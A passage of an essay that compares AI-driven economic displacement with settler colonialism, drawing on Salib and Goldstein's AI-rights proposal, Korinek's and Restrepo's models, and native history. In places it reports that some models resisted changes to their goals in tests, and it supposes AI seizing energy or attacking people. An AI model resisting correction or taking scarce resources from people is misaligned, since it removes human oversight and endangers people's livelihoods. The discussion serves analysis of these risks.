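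Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each deal is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep making deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. AI systems would also have something to lose, so courts could punish them. Salib and Goldstein would not give them a right to copy themselves without oversight, because the copies could soon outnumber people.

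They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have had less religious conflict recently. But Israel shut out Palestinian workers in October 2023 although its builders needed them. Governments sometimes give up profitable exchange when they are afraid, and in the model, fear drives both sides to attack.

Trade can also keep the peace on terms that are very bad for one side. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. But if one side has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 76 per cent from a war and the other side only 4 per cent. A peaceful division of 95 to 5 would still be better for both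 than fighting. Many native nations signed treaties from a similarly weak position.

Hawaii shows what can happen when a native government gives newcomers property rights. In 1850 the Hawaiian kingdom allowed foreigners to buy land outright, and by the 1890s they owned far more private land than Native Hawaiians. In 1887 an armed militia of mostly white residents forced the king to accept a constitution that gave many foreigners the vote and barred most Native Hawaiians from electing the upper house. In 1893 businessmen, mostly of American and European descent, overthrew the queen while United States marines stood by in Honolulu. AI systems have no foreign navy behind them, but Hawaii's planters had already turned their wealth into political power well before the marines landed.

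People who own nothing can be dangerous too. In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, revolted against their owners and destroyed the richest plantation colony in the Caribbean. If AI systems had aims of their own, there would be historical reasons to worry both about letting them own property and about forbidding it.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would stop protecting people if AI ran short of something people need to live. An AI short of energy would have a reason to take it all and "let humans starve in the dark". If it was short of computer chips, it could save them for its most valuable work and hire people for the rest, since nobody needs chips to stay alive. But chips run on electricity, and data centres and power stations take up land, so making more chips to ease that shortage could worsen shortages of energy and land.

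### Competing for land, power and chips

The economist Anton Korinek treats people and intelligent machines as two kinds of agent that use scarce resources and supply work. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* he compares the food people eat to the electricity machines use. He thinks machines could run an economy that produced only for other machines, without people as workers or customers. A 2018 talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, includes a simple version of his model:

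output = land^α × (human work + machine work)^(1 − α)

The model weights each kind of work by its productivity, and α is between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra bit of work adds less than the one before, whoever does it. In the more general version, machines keep improving, and both the value of human work and the number of people eventually fall towards zero. Korinek finds that people survive in any of three cases: AI agents own nothing, so people keep the income from land; AI has no use for the scarce resources that go into the goods people need; or AI cannot do without some kind of human work.

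Salib and Goldstein's proposal would remove the first of these protections by letting AI systems own property. People would then have to rely on AI systems not seeking their resources or still needing their work. Aboriginal people in Victoria had none of the three protections, because graziers owned property, wanted the land and could run sheep without Aboriginal labour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. If AI takes over every kind of work, output becomes:

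output = A × (computing power + human work)

Here A is the output from one unit of computing power, and human work is measured by the computing power needed to replace it. A worker earns what that computing power would cost, so wages stay above zero as long as computing power is scarce.

Workers' share of total income nevertheless falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that of all the world's computers at about 10²¹. By these figures, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But he cites an estimate that computers could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and human work would then be a negligible part of the economy.

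Even so, Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn more than before AI. A group of them could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market would have to pay workers collectively at least that much.

Aboriginal people in Victoria already had an economy that did not need settlers, but it did not protect them, because the settlers took the land it depended on. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, since the zone would have to compete for them. He replies that people would still be better off overall, because they would also receive the rising income from land: "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but not of a renter who owns no land. Restrepo and Korinek therefore disagree partly about how scarce land will be and who will own it.

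Higher wages would not restore people's leverage. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that in the economy he describes, nobody would miss them.

Memory chips are an early example of AI companies competing with ordinary customers. Phones and AI data centres both use them, so phone makers have to pay more when AI companies order more than the factories can supply. Buyers of cheap phones are likely to suffer most, because memory makes up a larger share of what those phones cost.

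The rise in memory prices resembles Korinek's model in that the people with the least money lose out first, although nobody set out to harm them. But manufacturers can build more memory factories, whereas the supply of land is nearly fixed. The two cases also differ because the buyers driving up memory prices are companies that sell AI to people, and a phone is much easier to live without than food.

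Americans still have considerable power over where companies can put data centres, and in November 2026 many local voters used it to oppose them.

These voters could refuse the use of land, so they did not need to strike or stop using AI. The 1976 land rights act gives Aboriginal owners in the Northern Territory a similar power, generally letting them refuse mineral exploration on their land. Both powers have limits. A company that loses a vote can build in another county or abroad, and a state government can take the decision away from towns.

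### Workers that companies own and copy

The biggest difference between AI agents and settlers is that companies make and own AI systems and can switch them off. Native peoples had no say in what settlers were like, and London had no comparable power over the colonists of New South Wales. But this control protects people only as far as it works. Salib and Goldstein point out that nobody knows how to reliably give AI the goals people intend, and that in tests some models have resisted attempts to change their goals. The companies may also have no reason to use their control to help the people AI replaces.

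Someone who loses work to AI might therefore do better to compare the owners of AI with settlers. In the 1830s planters took over Choctaw land in Mississippi and brought in enslaved people to work it. The state's enslaved population rose from about 66,000 in 1830 to 195,000 in 1840. The enslaved people gained nothing from this, but their labour meant the planters did not need the Choctaw. AI agents could fill the same economic role for their owners without wanting anything for themselves. They would then belong with Veracini's outsiders, whom settlers brought in to work. The parallel is limited to that role, because the enslaved people were also victims of the planters.

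Unlike settlers, who were a separate people, the owners of AI live in the same countries as the workers they might replace and answer to the same courts. Millions of ordinary people also own small parts of AI companies through pension funds. The Choctaw owned no share in the cotton plantations and could not vote for a government that would tax the plantations.

AI agents also do not need a homeland. Settlers wanted good farmland in places where they could expect to survive, and native people often already lived there. A data centre can stand in a desert if it has electricity and cooling, so it need not displace a farm. But a settler family could use only so much land, while there may be no obvious limit to how much computing power an AI company could use.

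Settlers also wanted to feel that they belonged to the country, which gave native people some influence over them. AI agents would have no such wish, so they would have no reason to force people to assimilate, as settlers did by putting native children in boarding schools. Anyone hoping to use shame to influence an AI economy would have to appeal to its human owners and to voters.

AI agents can multiply much faster than settlers. Ohio's settler population grew about thirteenfold in the first twenty years of the nineteenth century, which was extremely fast for growth that depended on migration and births. A company with enough chips could multiply its AI agents as much in a day. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, compares AI to the industrialisation of mental work, which used to be slow to expand because it had to come from human brains.

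AI agents could replace people without taking anything from them. A firm might stop hiring, and its former workers would keep their houses and savings. The closest colonial parallel is the separate Jewish economy in Palestine before 1948, which kept Arab workers out of jobs on land that Zionist organisations had bought legally. But those settlers also wanted the land, whereas AI companies have less need to take people's land after replacing them at work.

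### Whether replacement needs an intention

Wolfe's theory applies even if nobody plans the replacement, because he defined elimination as a tendency of institutions. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, companies could likewise make people unnecessary as each tries to keep up with its competitors. The comparison therefore does not fail merely because AI systems and their owners have no ill will toward anyone.

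But institutions act through people with their own interests. A grazier in Victoria might not have cared whether Aboriginal society survived, but he wanted pasture and gained when the people living on it were gone. Few AI companies now gain when an unemployed person loses his home or his vote. He is no longer useful to them, but he is not in their way either, so neglect is more likely than elimination.

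People get in the way when they own or control something that AI companies want. Voters who refuse a data centre are an obstacle in a small way, much as native people were an obstacle to settlers by staying at home. If AI came to need a large part of the world's land or energy, many more people would be in the way. How companies and governments respond to the towns that voted against data centres will therefore be better evidence about replacement than the number of jobs AI takes over. Wolfe's model will fit better than it does now if states repeatedly overrule the towns, and worse if companies pay what the towns ask or build somewhere else.

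Theories that do not depend on intentions can be hard to disprove. Critics complained that Wolfe's followers treated both exclusion and recognition as evidence of elimination. The argument about gradual disempowerment has a similar weakness. In its simplified model, wages rise before they collapse, so rising wages now are consistent with disaster later. Its proponents need to specify in advance what would count against it, such as wages that stay high for many years after AI can do nearly all work.

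### The objection to using colonisation as a metaphor

Some Indigenous scholars object to all such comparisons. In *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar, and K. Wayne Yang argued that decolonisation means returning land to Indigenous people. They complained that teachers and academics used the word for almost any improvement to schools or society. They argued that this lets settlers feel they are on the right side without giving anything back, and called it a "move to innocence". They considered describing every oppressed group as colonised to be another such move, because it hides that these groups may also live on Indigenous land.

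The objection applies to proposals to "decolonise" AI. Fairer pay for data labellers would be good, but it would not return any land. The objection also applies to a programmer in Melbourne who worries that AI will treat him as settlers treated Aboriginal people. He may see himself as the native in this comparison while living on land that settlers took from the Wurundjeri, whose descendants still live there.

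One can reply that comparing causes is different from claiming someone else's grievance. Domar compared Russian serfdom with American slavery to find out why landowners coerced workers, without having to claim that serfs and slaves had suffered the same things. One can likewise ask whether people are in more danger when nobody needs their work, without suggesting that a redundant programmer has suffered like the Cherokee or has a claim to land. Refusing to compare also discards evidence, because native peoples are among the few groups who have lived through a change of this kind and left a record of what protected them.

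The reply works only if the comparison is limited to causes and includes Indigenous people as more than a warning to others. AI also affects them directly, including through their land. In January 2025 the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta objected to plans for a huge AI data centre on its traditional territory. Its chief complained that the provincial government had not consulted the nation, and he was worried about how much water the project would take from the Smoky River.
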